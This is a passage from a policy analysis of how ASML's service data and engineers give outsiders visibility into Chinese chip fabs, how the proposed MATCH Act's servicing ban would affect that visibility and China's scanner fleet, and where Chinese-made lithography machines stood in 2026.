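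ASML also has a financial reason to want the data. University of Twente's *ASML increasing predictability* explains that some maintenance contracts make the manufacturer responsible for keeping a machine available, and ASML uses its corrected machine states for contractual purposes. Under such a contract, recorded downtime benefits the customer at ASML's expense, so neither could easily falsify the record alone. But ASML has no financial reason to expose secret production, so this safeguard doesn't cover it.

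ASML has published at least one total for a whole class of machines, saying in its annual report that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA EUV scanners by the end of 2025. It had booked six sales of these scanners by then. At the earlier model's rate of about 110 wafers an hour, one scanner could expose 400,000 wafers in five months of non-stop work, so the High-NA scanners were not exposing wafers most of the time. Estimating the wafer total from the number of machines would have given a figure that was far too high.

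The annual report doesn't state whether ASML took the total from machine logs or added up figures from its customers. Either way, ASML can produce a count across machines owned by several competing chipmakers and publish it without revealing any customer's share. A similar total for the immersion scanners in China would be much more useful to an outsider, but ASML doesn't publish one.

ASML may also have data that its customers lack. @lithos_graphein writes that the immersion scanners in China generate a stream of machine data that even the fabs running them can't see. The essay discusses this data as a guide to designing scanners, so the data may mostly describe how lenses, stages and lasers behave. The data also doesn't necessarily leave the fab, since it could stay on the machine until an engineer comes to read it.

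### How much ASML can see in China

ASML told Washington in 2026 that it would notice if any of its EUV machines lost its connection, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML monitors these machines online. The company has made no such public claim about its DUV machines, including those in China.

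Some indirect evidence suggests that ASML can monitor many of these machines. Its *Data Science Internship Data Analysis Global Support Center* describes a support team for all DUV models, based in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States. The team searches machine data for early signs that a particular scanner is drifting towards its limits. So people far from a fab can study an individual DUV machine, at least where the customer permits it.

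ASML's records of part replacements can have gaps. *Improving Wafer Table Swap Classification in Lithography Systems*, a Utrecht student thesis, is about detecting replacements of the wafer table, the part that holds the wafer in place. ASML's software recognises a swap by the diagnostic tests in ASML's standard procedure. Owners of its dry XT scanners sometimes buy a table from another supplier or skip steps in the procedure, so the software can miss the swap. It also reports too many swaps early in a table's life and misses many tables that ran until they failed. The resulting estimates of how long tables last don't match experience. For some parts, even ASML's own records might not give lifetimes accurate enough to estimate output from wear.

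None of these documents covers China separately, and how much remote access ASML has there is unknown. A Chinese fab might let its scanners send data continuously. It might instead send a log file only when the engineers on site can't fix a fault, in which case ASML would have detailed data about serious faults but none about normal operation. Or it might let engineers read the logs inside the fab but not take copies out. ASML could clear this up by saying how many of its DUV machines in China send it data, and how often.

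Export rules give ASML a reason to know at least how each machine is configured. The company is allowed to maintain advanced DUV scanners in China but not to upgrade them beyond narrow limits, as Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* explains. To stay within those limits, an engineer has to check the software version and installed options.

If ASML still services a disconnected scanner, an engineer could read the laser's pulse counter at each six-monthly service and work out how much light the machine had used since the last one. That reading would be a better guide than any parts count to whether the scanner had been busy or idle.

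### Stopping a machine from a distance

In May 2024, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML and TSMC could disable their most advanced machines. According to the fuller text in Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, the remote shut-off applies to EUV scanners. The Dutch government had asked ASML about the danger of an invasion and run simulations of one, and ASML reassured officials that it could stop the machines remotely. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

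Baazil and Koc (2025), in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), repeat the claim and add that a Taiwanese minister later confirmed it. They covered ASML for Bloomberg and write that they uncovered the story themselves, so their book isn't independent confirmation of the news report. The minister's statement is further evidence, although Baazil and Koc suggest that the minister may have been hoping to deter China.

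Neither account explains how the switch works. According to Bloomberg's sources, the ability to use it comes with the regular servicing and updates that an EUV machine needs. If so, ASML can send commands to the machine as well as receive data from it. ASML may still be unable to read everything the machine stores, and the reports give no reason to think it could stop a DUV scanner in Shanghai. The switch may also matter less than it sounds, since EUV machines depend on ASML's spare parts anyway.

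The story about the remote shut-off could still lead Chinese fabs to share less data. Their managers can't be sure that the shut-off is limited to EUV machines, and the safest protection against a remote command is to disconnect the machine, which would also cut off the data going to ASML.

### What ASML may pass on

ASML says it can't access its customers' proprietary data, according to the Bangkok Post. This seems to conflict with software that looks for productivity problems in customers' fabs. Most likely, "proprietary" covers circuit patterns, recipes and yields, while ASML treats a machine's condition and running time as service data. The boundary depends on contracts that neither side publishes, and it probably varies. Some customers, including TSMC, have joint service contracts under which they do part of the routine maintenance and can access their own machines' systems.

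ASML refuses to discuss its customers with the press. Before broadcasting its December 2025 story about parts for China, Nieuwsuur (2025) sent the company a list of five shipments to Chinese firms with alleged defence ties and asked whether the firms were customers. ASML replied that it never shares information about other companies or customers. It did say the goods were older, generic parts and materials that needed no export licence. This partly answers van der Lugt's complaint that nobody knew what the parts were, though "generic" is ASML's own description. ASML's silence did not keep the alleged customers' names secret, because the reporters had found the shipments in export data.

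Governments have stronger means of getting answers. Under the European Union's rules on dual-use goods (civilian goods with possible military uses), exporters must keep records of their exports for at least five years and show them to the authorities on request. A licence application normally also includes the buyer's statement of what the goods are for. These duties cover sales and intended uses. Licences can carry extra conditions, but those attached to ASML's are not public, so it is unclear whether the company must report what a customer does with a scanner after delivery.

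Legislators in Washington have also obtained data from toolmakers. In November 2024, the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to ASML and four other large equipment makers to ask about their Chinese business. The committee's report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, uses their sales data, which for the foreign companies run into March and April 2025. The data were detailed enough to separate restricted buyers from unrestricted ones and state-owned companies from private ones. Most of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024 came from state-owned enterprises, whose share of each company's worldwide revenue had more than doubled since 2022.

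ASML's confidentiality therefore has limits, at least for sales. Unlike the published regional totals, sales records show who bought a scanner, but they don't show how much the buyer prints with it. A request for logs would be more intrusive, and some customers would probably claim that ASML had no right to hand them over.

Chinese law adds another obstacle. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. This ban covers logs on a server in Shanghai more clearly than copies that ASML already holds in the Netherlands. But China also requires a security review before companies send "important data" abroad, and officials could decide that this includes data on an advanced fab's output. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data that bear on national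 security and interests, which puts engineers at risk as well as the company.

The Economist reports that China recently introduced regulations that let it penalise foreign companies for complying with American sanctions or export controls. If Washington required ASML to report on Chinese fabs in order to keep servicing them, the company might have to break one country's rules. It could avoid this by having no data to report, which is an argument for collecting less.

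### The "eyes and ears" affair

Baazil and Koc allege that ASML once offered to provide such reports. Their account begins in January 2023, when the Netherlands agreed with the United States to restrict exports of advanced DUV machines to China. The restrictions would start that September and take full effect in January 2024. Until then, under an informal understanding, ASML would ship only a limited number of machines it was already contracted to deliver.

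According to the book, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, sold more than that. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, told him that the company was entering dangerous territory and had to regain Washington's trust. American officials also wanted ASML to stop servicing the machines already in China. Wennink allegedly proposed that the company keep its service business there and have its engineers report on developments at its Chinese customers.

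The book quotes a senior American official as saying that ASML could be "Washington's eyes and ears in China", the phrase that made the story famous. The Tom's Hardware headline attributes the phrase to ASML's proposal, which makes the alleged offer sound more explicit than it does in the article.

ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) rejected the whole account. ASML called any reference to an offer to act on behalf of a government, and any claim that it had knowingly broken an agreement, "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". It said it had told Baazil and Koc in writing before publication that statements in the book were highly inaccurate. It did not give its own version of the conversations with Washington.

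Baazil and Koc give reasons to take their book seriously. They say they spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved, and that no important revelation rests on one side's account alone. But nearly all of those people spoke anonymously, ASML did not cooperate, and no document recording the offer has become public. Some sources may also have had their own motives. Van der Lugt claims that Koc admitted, in a private conversation, that some earlier stories about ASML relied on information the American government had deliberately leaked. Nobody has verified this claim, and even if it is true, the leaked information could still have been accurate.

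The two versions may conflict less than they seem to. A company trying to save its service contracts would have good reason to point out that its engineers see inside Chinese fabs, and that the West would lose this view if they left. An official could easily hear that as an offer, and the company could still honestly deny having made one. This is only a guess, but it would explain why several sources confirmed the story and ASML flatly rejected it.

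### What suspicion does to the data

Whether or not Wennink made the offer, Chinese customers now have to consider the possibility. The DIGITIMES commentary *ASML hit by explosive spy allegations, testing limits of semiconductor neutrality* treats the affair as a test of whether ASML can stay neutral. ASML has had almost the whole market for new immersion scanners, so customers can't realistically switch suppliers in the short term, though Tom's Hardware suggests that distrustful ones might look for alternatives. A suspicious fab is more likely to keep its scanners and restrict what ASML can learn from them. It could disconnect the machines, edit the logs before sending them, escort engineers more closely or train its own staff to do the routine work.

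Such precautions may not cost much. The University of Twente puts the cost of downtime at up to tens of thousands of euros an hour. If losing remote diagnosis added 20 hours of downtime a year at €50,000 an hour, each scanner would cost its owner an extra €1 million a year, or between 1 and 2 percent of the price of a new immersion machine. That expense would matter to a fab printing ordinary chips, but very little to one making processors for Huawei with state support.

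Fabs outside China have their own reasons for caution. TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete with each other, and all of them have to trust ASML to keep their data separate and secure. Baazil and Koc mention that ASML caught an employee stealing confidential data at its headquarters, and that the employee then went to work for Huawei. An employee like that could take more if ASML stored more production data.

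The fabs that outsiders most want to measure are therefore the ones most likely to stop sharing data. As long as most Chinese scanners stay connected, a fab that disconnects stands out, which is itself a clue. If fear of spying leads every Chinese fab to disconnect, outsiders will no longer be able to use disconnection to tell a fab printing AI processors from one making chips for washing machines.

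## What is lost and gained when the vendor stops servicing

A Chinese fab that distrusts ASML can disconnect its scanners, but it still needs the company's engineers. A ban on servicing would take the engineers away too. Supporters in Washington expect the machines to deteriorate without them, while opponents expect Chinese companies to take over the work. Both sides argue about how many chips the scanners would keep making, but say much less about how anyone outside China would find out.

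### American staff, American parts and Dutch licences

The first limits on servicing depended on who did the work. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred "US persons" (US citizens, permanent residents and companies) from helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips without a licence, even if the equipment contained nothing American. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but it could send engineers of other nationalities, so the scanners kept running. A 2023 revision exempted many Americans working for companies based in allied countries.

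Washington also controls the supply of some parts. A part shipped from the United States to an advanced Chinese fab needs an American licence, no matter who installs it, and the government claims authority over some foreign goods that contain American parts or come directly from American technology. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute point out that Cymer, ASML's laser subsidiary, is in California. Withholding its replacement laser chambers could eventually stop a Dutch machine. In December 2024 the Commerce Department also restricted software that unlocks DUV scanners for multi-patterning, though Fedasiuk and Torres think this did little to slow Huawei.

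The Dutch rules apply to particular models. If a scanner needs an export licence, ASML also needs permission to supply parts and software to maintain it. Once the Netherlands added the NXT:1970i and 1980i in September 2024, the rules covered most of the recent immersion scanners in China, and the Dutch government could have ended much of the servicing by letting licences lapse. Bloomberg had reported in August that the government planned to let some lapse at the end of the year. Dick Schoof, then prime minister, said he would weigh ASML's interests against the American pressure, according to *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as “economically motivated”* (van Gerven, 2024).

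No general cut-off followed. In April 2026, Fedasiuk and Torres still described ASML's maintenance visits to Chinese fabs and asked Congress to help end them. The Dutch government may have refused individual licences in the meantime.

### What the MATCH Act would forbid

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would go much further. As introduced on 2 April, it defines servicing as any work on equipment or components, "whether in-person or remote". This includes installation, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance, so ASML could not discuss a fault with a covered fab even by phone.

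Diagnosis is on the list too, so the ban would end ASML's remote support as well as its visits. The definition doesn't mention collecting data, so ASML could perhaps argue that it may still receive logs if it does nothing with them. A fab would have no reason to send logs, though, if it got no help in return.

The bill applies to foreign equipment with any controlled American content, or with a chip made using American technology, which covers practically every scanner. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary from the House sponsor's office, lists the fabs of CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC as targets, along with their subsidiaries and affiliates. The bill exempts existing fabs that foreign companies own and run, so ASML could keep servicing Samsung's scanners in Shaanxi and SK Hynix's in Jiangsu.

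Baumgartner softened the text within three weeks, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | As introduced, 2 April 2026 | Committee substitute, late April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt matching rules | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| New equipment for covered fabs | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
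| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

A licence requirement alone would let the Commerce Department refuse every application, approve them all or attach conditions. But the substitute also asks officials to certify that they review service applications "under the same standard", immediately after a passage on the presumption of denial for exports. A strict official could conclude that the presumption also covers servicing, though the phrase may mean only that American and allied governments should judge applications alike. Baumgartner used the same wording in June in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), an attempt to attach the act to the annual defence bill.

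The Senate's companion bill, S. 4281, puts more emphasis on diplomacy and describes an agreement with allies, supported by positive incentives, as the most sustainable route. But it appears to be the stricter of the two bills on servicing, which @lithos_graphein reports it would cut off. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* regards the servicing clause as critical to aligning Dutch and Japanese controls with American ones. It also notes that a future administration could not undo the controls by itself, though it can undo ordinary export rules that way.

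In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). MeriTalk reports that the House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, while senators were still stuck on theirs.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip measures to the final defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The measures were probably the same three bills as in July. Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported a warning from the Democratic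 senator Ruben Gallego that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. As of 8 December 2026, the act was not law.

### How a scanner declines without its vendor

A scanner would keep running for a time after ASML's engineers left, but its performance would decline. Its overlay would probably suffer first. The fab can correct some of the drift itself, but worn stages and ageing optics cause errors that no setting can remove. Once the scanner could no longer print the critical layers of a 7-nanometre chip, the owner might move it to coarser layers, where it could work for years.

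Repairs would also take longer. ASML's engineers can compare a fault with thousands of earlier ones, while a fab's own staff might have to try one part after another. Once they found the broken part, they would have to get a replacement from their own stocks, a local firm, a smuggler or another scanner.

The owners would have time to prepare, because under the House substitute the controls on allied companies might not take effect for up to 300 days. A fab that bought parts at twice its normal rate during that time would store about ten months' supply. Both House texts require officials to take steps against stockpiling before they grant extra time, but those passages cover equipment in general and set no limit on spare parts.

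Stripping other scanners for parts is of limited help when the part wears out with use, because moving a part to another scanner doesn't extend its life. The laser module imagined earlier lasts a million wafer passes. If China has 350 immersion scanners and their modules are half worn on average, the modules have 175 million passes left in total. At the rate assumed earlier, the fleet would use them up in about four months.

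Someone can still choose what to print with the passes that remain. On the pessimistic assumptions used earlier, Huawei's target of 1.6 million AI dies takes 15.5 million passes. The half-worn modules could cover that target for 11 years, though they would keep the whole fleet running for only four months. If they lasted a tenth as long, they would still cover it for a year. Beijing would have to make other chipmakers give up their modules, and other parts would fail in the meantime. Even so, a shortage of this kind would affect ordinary chips long before it had to affect AI chips.

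Parts that break at random, such as circuit boards and motors, follow a different pattern. Suppose each working scanner has f serious faults a year, local firms can repair a share r of them, and one stripped scanner supplies the parts for s other repairs. A fleet that starts with N₀ scanners then shrinks after t years to

N = N₀ × e^(−f × (1 − r) × t ÷ s)

The next table starts with 350 scanners and assumes two serious faults per machine per year. All the inputs are guesses.

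| Repairs from one stripped scanner | Share of faults local firms can repair | Scanners working after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 212 | 29 |
| 10 | None | 287 | 129 |
| 10 | Half | 317 | 212 |
| 10 | 90% | 343 | 317 |

The outcome depends most on how many faults Chinese firms can repair. If they can fix nine out of ten, the ban barely reduces the number of working machines after five years. If they can fix none, the fleet loses between two-thirds and nine-tenths of its machines.

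Published estimates differ just as much. The Center for a New American Security expects a cut-off to degrade China's immersion scanners significantly within about a year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it could make Huawei's machines obsolete "within a few years". Neither forecast includes measurements from scanners that have gone without service. "Obsolete" could also mean either that the machines stop working or that they keep working while competitors' chips improve.

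Two earlier withdrawals by American equipment makers show little about what happens to a scanner without servicing, because those companies mostly supplied etching, deposition and inspection machines. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese DRAM start-up, stalled within months of losing its American suppliers in late 2018, but it had barely begun production when they left. YMTC lost American engineers in October 2022 and went on making flash memory, using more and more Chinese equipment.

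### The case for letting the machines wear out

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the scanners China already owns could run indefinitely if ASML keeps maintaining them, so a ban on new sales would leave Huawei with most of what it needs. FDD Action calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain" because so few companies make the machines, which need constant attention from the people who built them. It is much harder to smuggle a team of experienced engineers into a fab twice a year than to smuggle a chip past customs.

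The ban can be costly even if it doesn't stop all the scanners. In the second row of the table, Chinese owners lose 63 machines in the first year, which would cost about $5 billion to buy new. They would also have to train engineers, build up a repair industry and accept lower yields while they learned. This would take money and skilled people away from expanding production.

Fedasiuk and Torres would tie the service restriction to a scanner's technical capabilities, regardless of who owns it. This is sensible because owners can move scanners between fabs and switch them between products. A ban that covered only fabs known to make advanced chips would let ASML maintain machines that Huawei could use later.

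Their case is weaker for AI chips. Even in the second row, 129 scanners remain after five years, while Huawei's 2026 target needs about 11 on the starting assumptions and 59 on the worst ones. Huawei will presumably want to make far more dies by then. A target ten times as high would need about 110 scanners on the starting assumptions, and the lost machines would then start to matter. But in the first few years, the ban would limit AI chip production only if the scanners' owners could not or would not give it priority, or if overlay got so bad that few of the remaining scanners could print critical layers.

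Supporters could reply that even a small delay is valuable if the next few years decide who leads in AI. @lithos_graphein thinks this belief drives much of the urgency in Washington but disagrees with it, arguing that the chips China can make today will become obsolete and that time favors the US. The two sides could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the ban because they care about different years. The one-year column matters most to someone concerned about 2028, while someone concerned about 2035 will want to know what Chinese engineers learn from five years of repairing scanners by themselves.

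### What ASML and the Dutch government object to

ASML argues that others would take over the work, and that a ban on servicing would speed up the development of Chinese machines. But Fouquet, its chief executive, said in December 2024 that the ban on EUV sales would leave China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind, according to TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban Causes China’s Chip-Making to Lag* (2024). He distinguished this from the American view that ASML should also stop servicing machines. The distinction is reasonable, because China has no known ASML EUV machine to learn from, but it has hundreds of immersion scanners and thousands of people who work with them every day.

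ASML has up to $9 billion in machine and service sales at stake, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). But some of the best evidence for ASML's argument comes from its opponents. Fedasiuk and Torres write that Chinese engineers have reportedly built their own tools to make 7-nanometre chips on ASML's older machines. Engineers who can do that could probably also learn to maintain the machines. Making a replacement lens or a precise stage would be much harder, and ASML has not said publicly which repairs it thinks Chinese firms could manage.

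The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the act's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that it objects on grounds of sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. Sjoerdsma and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, promised to do everything in their power to stop the bill, and the European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation.

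ASML's argument depends on Chinese firms being able to repair scanners, but the Dutch argument about sovereignty does not. The sovereignty argument also leaves room for a compromise, since a government that objects to American coercion could still choose to limit servicing on its own. The MATCH Act allows for this, because the United States does not extend its own controls if all the allied supplier countries adopt equivalent ones in time.

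### Who would inherit the machines and their data

According to @lithos_graphein, Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese maker of lithography equipment, would likely take over the servicing if ASML left. It would then be free to service around 350 immersion scanners and study them part by part. The essay compares this to flying 350 American stealth bombers to China and leaving them there.

The comparison is loose, because the scanners are already in China and an owner could take one apart at any time. Owners probably hold back because they depend on ASML, which could stop supporting a fab's other machines if it found that the fab had taken one apart for a competitor. After a ban, they would no longer have that support to lose. But some scanners are apparently in storage, and a determined owner could have sacrificed one long ago, so a ban would only make this kind of study easier.

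The argument about data is more original. A company that maintains hundreds of scanners learns which parts fail, under what conditions and after how much use. @lithos_graphein says ASML relies on this information to improve its designs, and no engineer could get it by dismantling a single machine. Aishengna would also gain customers. According to the essay, even Nikon can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs, although they are as good as ASML's, and ASML's continued sales keep newcomers out in the same way.

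Some of the data might stay locked after ASML leaves. If even the fabs can't see it, as @lithos_graphein claims, Aishengna's engineers would have to break the protection, replace the software or install their own sensors. The essay also says that lithography has no shortcuts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a service ban would quickly make export controls irrelevant. A more modest version of that claim seems likely to be right. Aishengna would still need years to learn from the scanners, but it would have hundreds of them in daily production to learn from, and ASML would no longer do the repairs.

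Service records that could help measure Chinese chip production would not necessarily disappear. A Chinese company, rather than a Dutch one, would keep them, and the Chinese government could probably read them whenever it wanted.

### What outsiders could still learn about one fab

Suppose a Chinese chipmaker owns the fab from the earlier example, whose ten immersion scanners make 14 million passes a year, and ASML services the scanners. The table below compares the best evidence available outside China before a ban, one year after it and five years after it. Much of the evidence in the first column is available only to ASML. The ranges for working scanners come from the first and last rows of the previous table.

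| | Before the ban | One year after | Five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners present | Engineers see all ten | A list at least a year old | The owner may have sold, moved or stripped several |
| Scanners working | 10 | About 6 to 10 | About 1 to 9 |
| Wafer passes | Pulse counters, readable at each half-yearly service | A rough ceiling from old parts records | No useful ceiling |
| Parts | Deliveries, installations and returns | Estimated stocks, smuggling cases | Whatever local suppliers disclose |
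| Software and options | Engineers check them | Last known version | Possibly replaced by the owner |
| Type of chip | Dismantled products, hints from logs | Dismantled products | Dismantled products |

ASML's old records would still be useful for a short time after the ban. Suppose they show that the fab had ten laser modules in use, half worn on average, and eight unused spares. Together they have 13 million passes left, about 11 months of normal production. If the fab's products kept reaching the market in the usual quantities after those 11 months, it must have found another source of modules. An outsider could then tell that the ban wasn't fully working, but not whether the fab was repairing old modules or buying smuggled ones.

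The ceiling on the fab's capacity becomes less reliable every month after servicing stops. The fab may have been hiding a stockpile, it may take modules from a closed plant in another province, and local firms may learn to rebuild them. After five years, ASML would know what the fab owned in its last year of service but little about its current state. Anyone estimating its capacity would have to guess how many scanners still worked, how fast they ran and which layers they could still print. If anywhere from one to nine scanners might still be working, the first guess alone could be wrong by a factor of nine.

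Some evidence would remain. Engineers outside China could still buy Huawei's products, take them apart and measure the chips. Satellite images and electricity use could show whether the fab was open. The exempt foreign fabs would provide new evidence, because ASML would still service their scanners and know how quickly those scanners used up parts. If one of these fabs ordered far more laser chambers than its own machines needed, the extra ones might be going to a Chinese fab.

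### Weighing lost output against lost knowledge

A ban on servicing could reduce China's chip production by a lot or by very little, and it would remove the best way to find out which. If output fell by 60 percent, a government relying on public evidence might notice only that Huawei had fewer phones and accelerators to sell, which a memory shortage could also cause. If output hardly fell because local firms had learned to do the repairs, the government might believe for years that the ban was working.

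Supporters of the ban can reply, with good reason, that Washington would lose no information, because most of the knowledge at risk belongs to ASML and there is no public sign that any government receives production data from it. On this view, letting Huawei keep its scanners in good condition for the sake of unused records on a server in the Netherlands would be foolish.

But ASML's knowledge still has some value to governments, because they could ask for it later, or negotiate for part of it, as long as ASML is still in the fabs. The MATCH Act would create a need for it, since both House texts require officials to identify the fabs in China that make advanced chips every year. The committee substitute also sets up a confidential channel for companies to share information for this purpose. ASML could be very helpful in the first year's review, but by the fourth it would have had no engineers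 in those fabs for about three years.

Better estimates would also matter for other decisions. Faisal notes that Washington still lets Nvidia's H200 processors into China case by case. One common argument for such sales is that Huawei would otherwise supply the market itself, but that depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Officials who overestimated the damage from a service ban might refuse sales in the belief that China had no alternative, while underestimating it might lead them to approve sales to compete with chips that Huawei could not produce.

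The substitute's licence requirement allows something between a ban and the present arrangement. The Commerce Department could approve basic maintenance on condition that ASML reports each scanner's location, software version and pulse count. It could also refuse upgrades and limit the supply of parts to what the machines use up. These terms would deny China less output than a full ban would in its supporters' best case, but the reports would show whether output was rising or falling. If Chinese fabs refused service on those terms, or Beijing forbade ASML to report, the scanners would lose ASML's service as they would under a ban, but by a Chinese decision.

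A full ban would be harder to correct than conditional licences. If the ban failed, Congress could let it expire after five years and ASML could apply to return, but by then the fabs might have repair firms they trusted more, and scanners so heavily modified that ASML's engineers no longer recognised them. If the licences failed, the Commerce Department could stop granting them. With so little evidence about how scanners age without service, it is better to try the more easily corrected policy first, unless one is confident that the next two or three years matter more than all the later ones.

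## How Chinese-made machines change what outsiders can see

A ban on servicing would cut ASML off from scanners it has already sold, but no foreign company sells, ships or repairs Chinese-made scanners in the first place. Most of the evidence described so far therefore doesn't exist for them. In late 2026 China has only a handful of domestically made immersion scanners, and no public evidence shows any of them printing chips for sale.

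### Where China's immersion scanners stand

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* revealed that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. Reuters soon identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and it has taken in teams from two other scanner makers, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and Yuliangsheng. It planned to make about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

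"Mass production" here means building scanners, in very small numbers, rather than using them to make chips. A scanner starts as a prototype in its maker's workshop, then goes to a fab for a trial, where engineers run test wafers through it and fix faults. In volume use, it runs around the clock, printing chips for sale. JPMorgan analysts made the same distinction in July, noting that a machine in volume use has to stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafers.

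Sources disagree about whether the five scanners have arrived. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered them. A day earlier, Reuters had said delivery was expected during 2026, and in August Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* still listed the machines as due. At least one Chinese machine is in a fab, since SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner since September 2025.

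In September 2026 the Financial Times reported a higher figure, 12 DUV machines from Yuliangsheng by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). As TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* points out, the Financial Times describes Yuliangsheng as a company building its own machine, while Reuters describes Yuliangsheng's team as working inside Aishengna. The two companies share an address in Shanghai, so they may be two names for one programme. If they are, the 12 might include prototypes or dry machines, or the target might have risen. If the programmes are separate, the total could reach 17. Tom's Hardware attributes the limit of five to delays in component supply, which makes a quick jump to 12 doubtful.

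SMEE is the oldest of the three makers and has the longest record of announcing machines early. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, it has steadily sold only simple machines that use 365-nanometre light. It prototyped a dry 193-nanometre scanner in 2011 and said in May 2025 that this model was in mass production, but AI Futures Project found negligible sales. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced a 28-nanometre machine in an online post that soon disappeared. In March 2026 SMEE said its immersion scanner was in the last stage of customer validation. According to an unsourced post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on an online forum, the first batch has already been delivered and is running at 150 wafers an hour, but no more reliable source supports this.

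In November SMEE said that more than 90 percent of the key components in its chip-printing machines were Chinese and that the machines were advancing into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The claim covers its machines in general, so it may be the dry model that is entering volume production. If the 90 percent is a count of components, a scanner with a foreign lens and laser could still meet it.

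| Machine | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| SMEE's dry 193-nanometre scanner | On sale, with few known buyers |
| SMEE's immersion scanner | Trial, by SMEE's own account |
| Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner | Trial at SMIC and on Huawei's lines |
| Aishengna's immersion scanner | First machines built for trials, possibly to Yuliangsheng's design |
| EUV machine in Shenzhen | Prototype that had made no working chips by December 2025 |

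Neither Aishengna nor Yuliangsheng has published figures for speed or overlay. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from the late 2000s. SMIC and Huawei are testing the Yuliangsheng machine on chips simpler than AI processors, and SMIC still runs its production on ASML machines.

### The EUV prototype

China's EUV programme is much further from volume use. *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* (Potkin, Reuters, December 2025) reported that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor because the team made it many times larger than ASML's machines to get more power. It had produced EUV light but not a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

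The main obstacle is the mirrors, because the team has struggled to get any comparable to those Zeiss of Germany makes for ASML. Chinese light sources are also weak. Tom's Hardware reports that a group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. With a sixth of the light, each exposure would take about six times as long, even with mirrors as good as Zeiss's. A lot of work would also remain after a first working chip. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, but its EUV machines printed no commercial chips until 2019.

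According to Potkin's sources, the team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through chains of companies that hid the buyer. ASML's denial that it shipped EUV parts to China can still be true, because it covers only ASML's own shipments. Staff worked under false names, and the prototype ran for most of a year before it became public through people who talked to a reporter. No sales figure, customs table or service record had revealed it.

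### How soon Chinese machines could reach volume use

The most detailed public forecast comes from AI Futures Project, which expects Chinese immersion scanners to be printing 7-nanometre chips commercially between 2032 and 2038, with 2035 as the middle estimate. It derives these dates from ASML's history.

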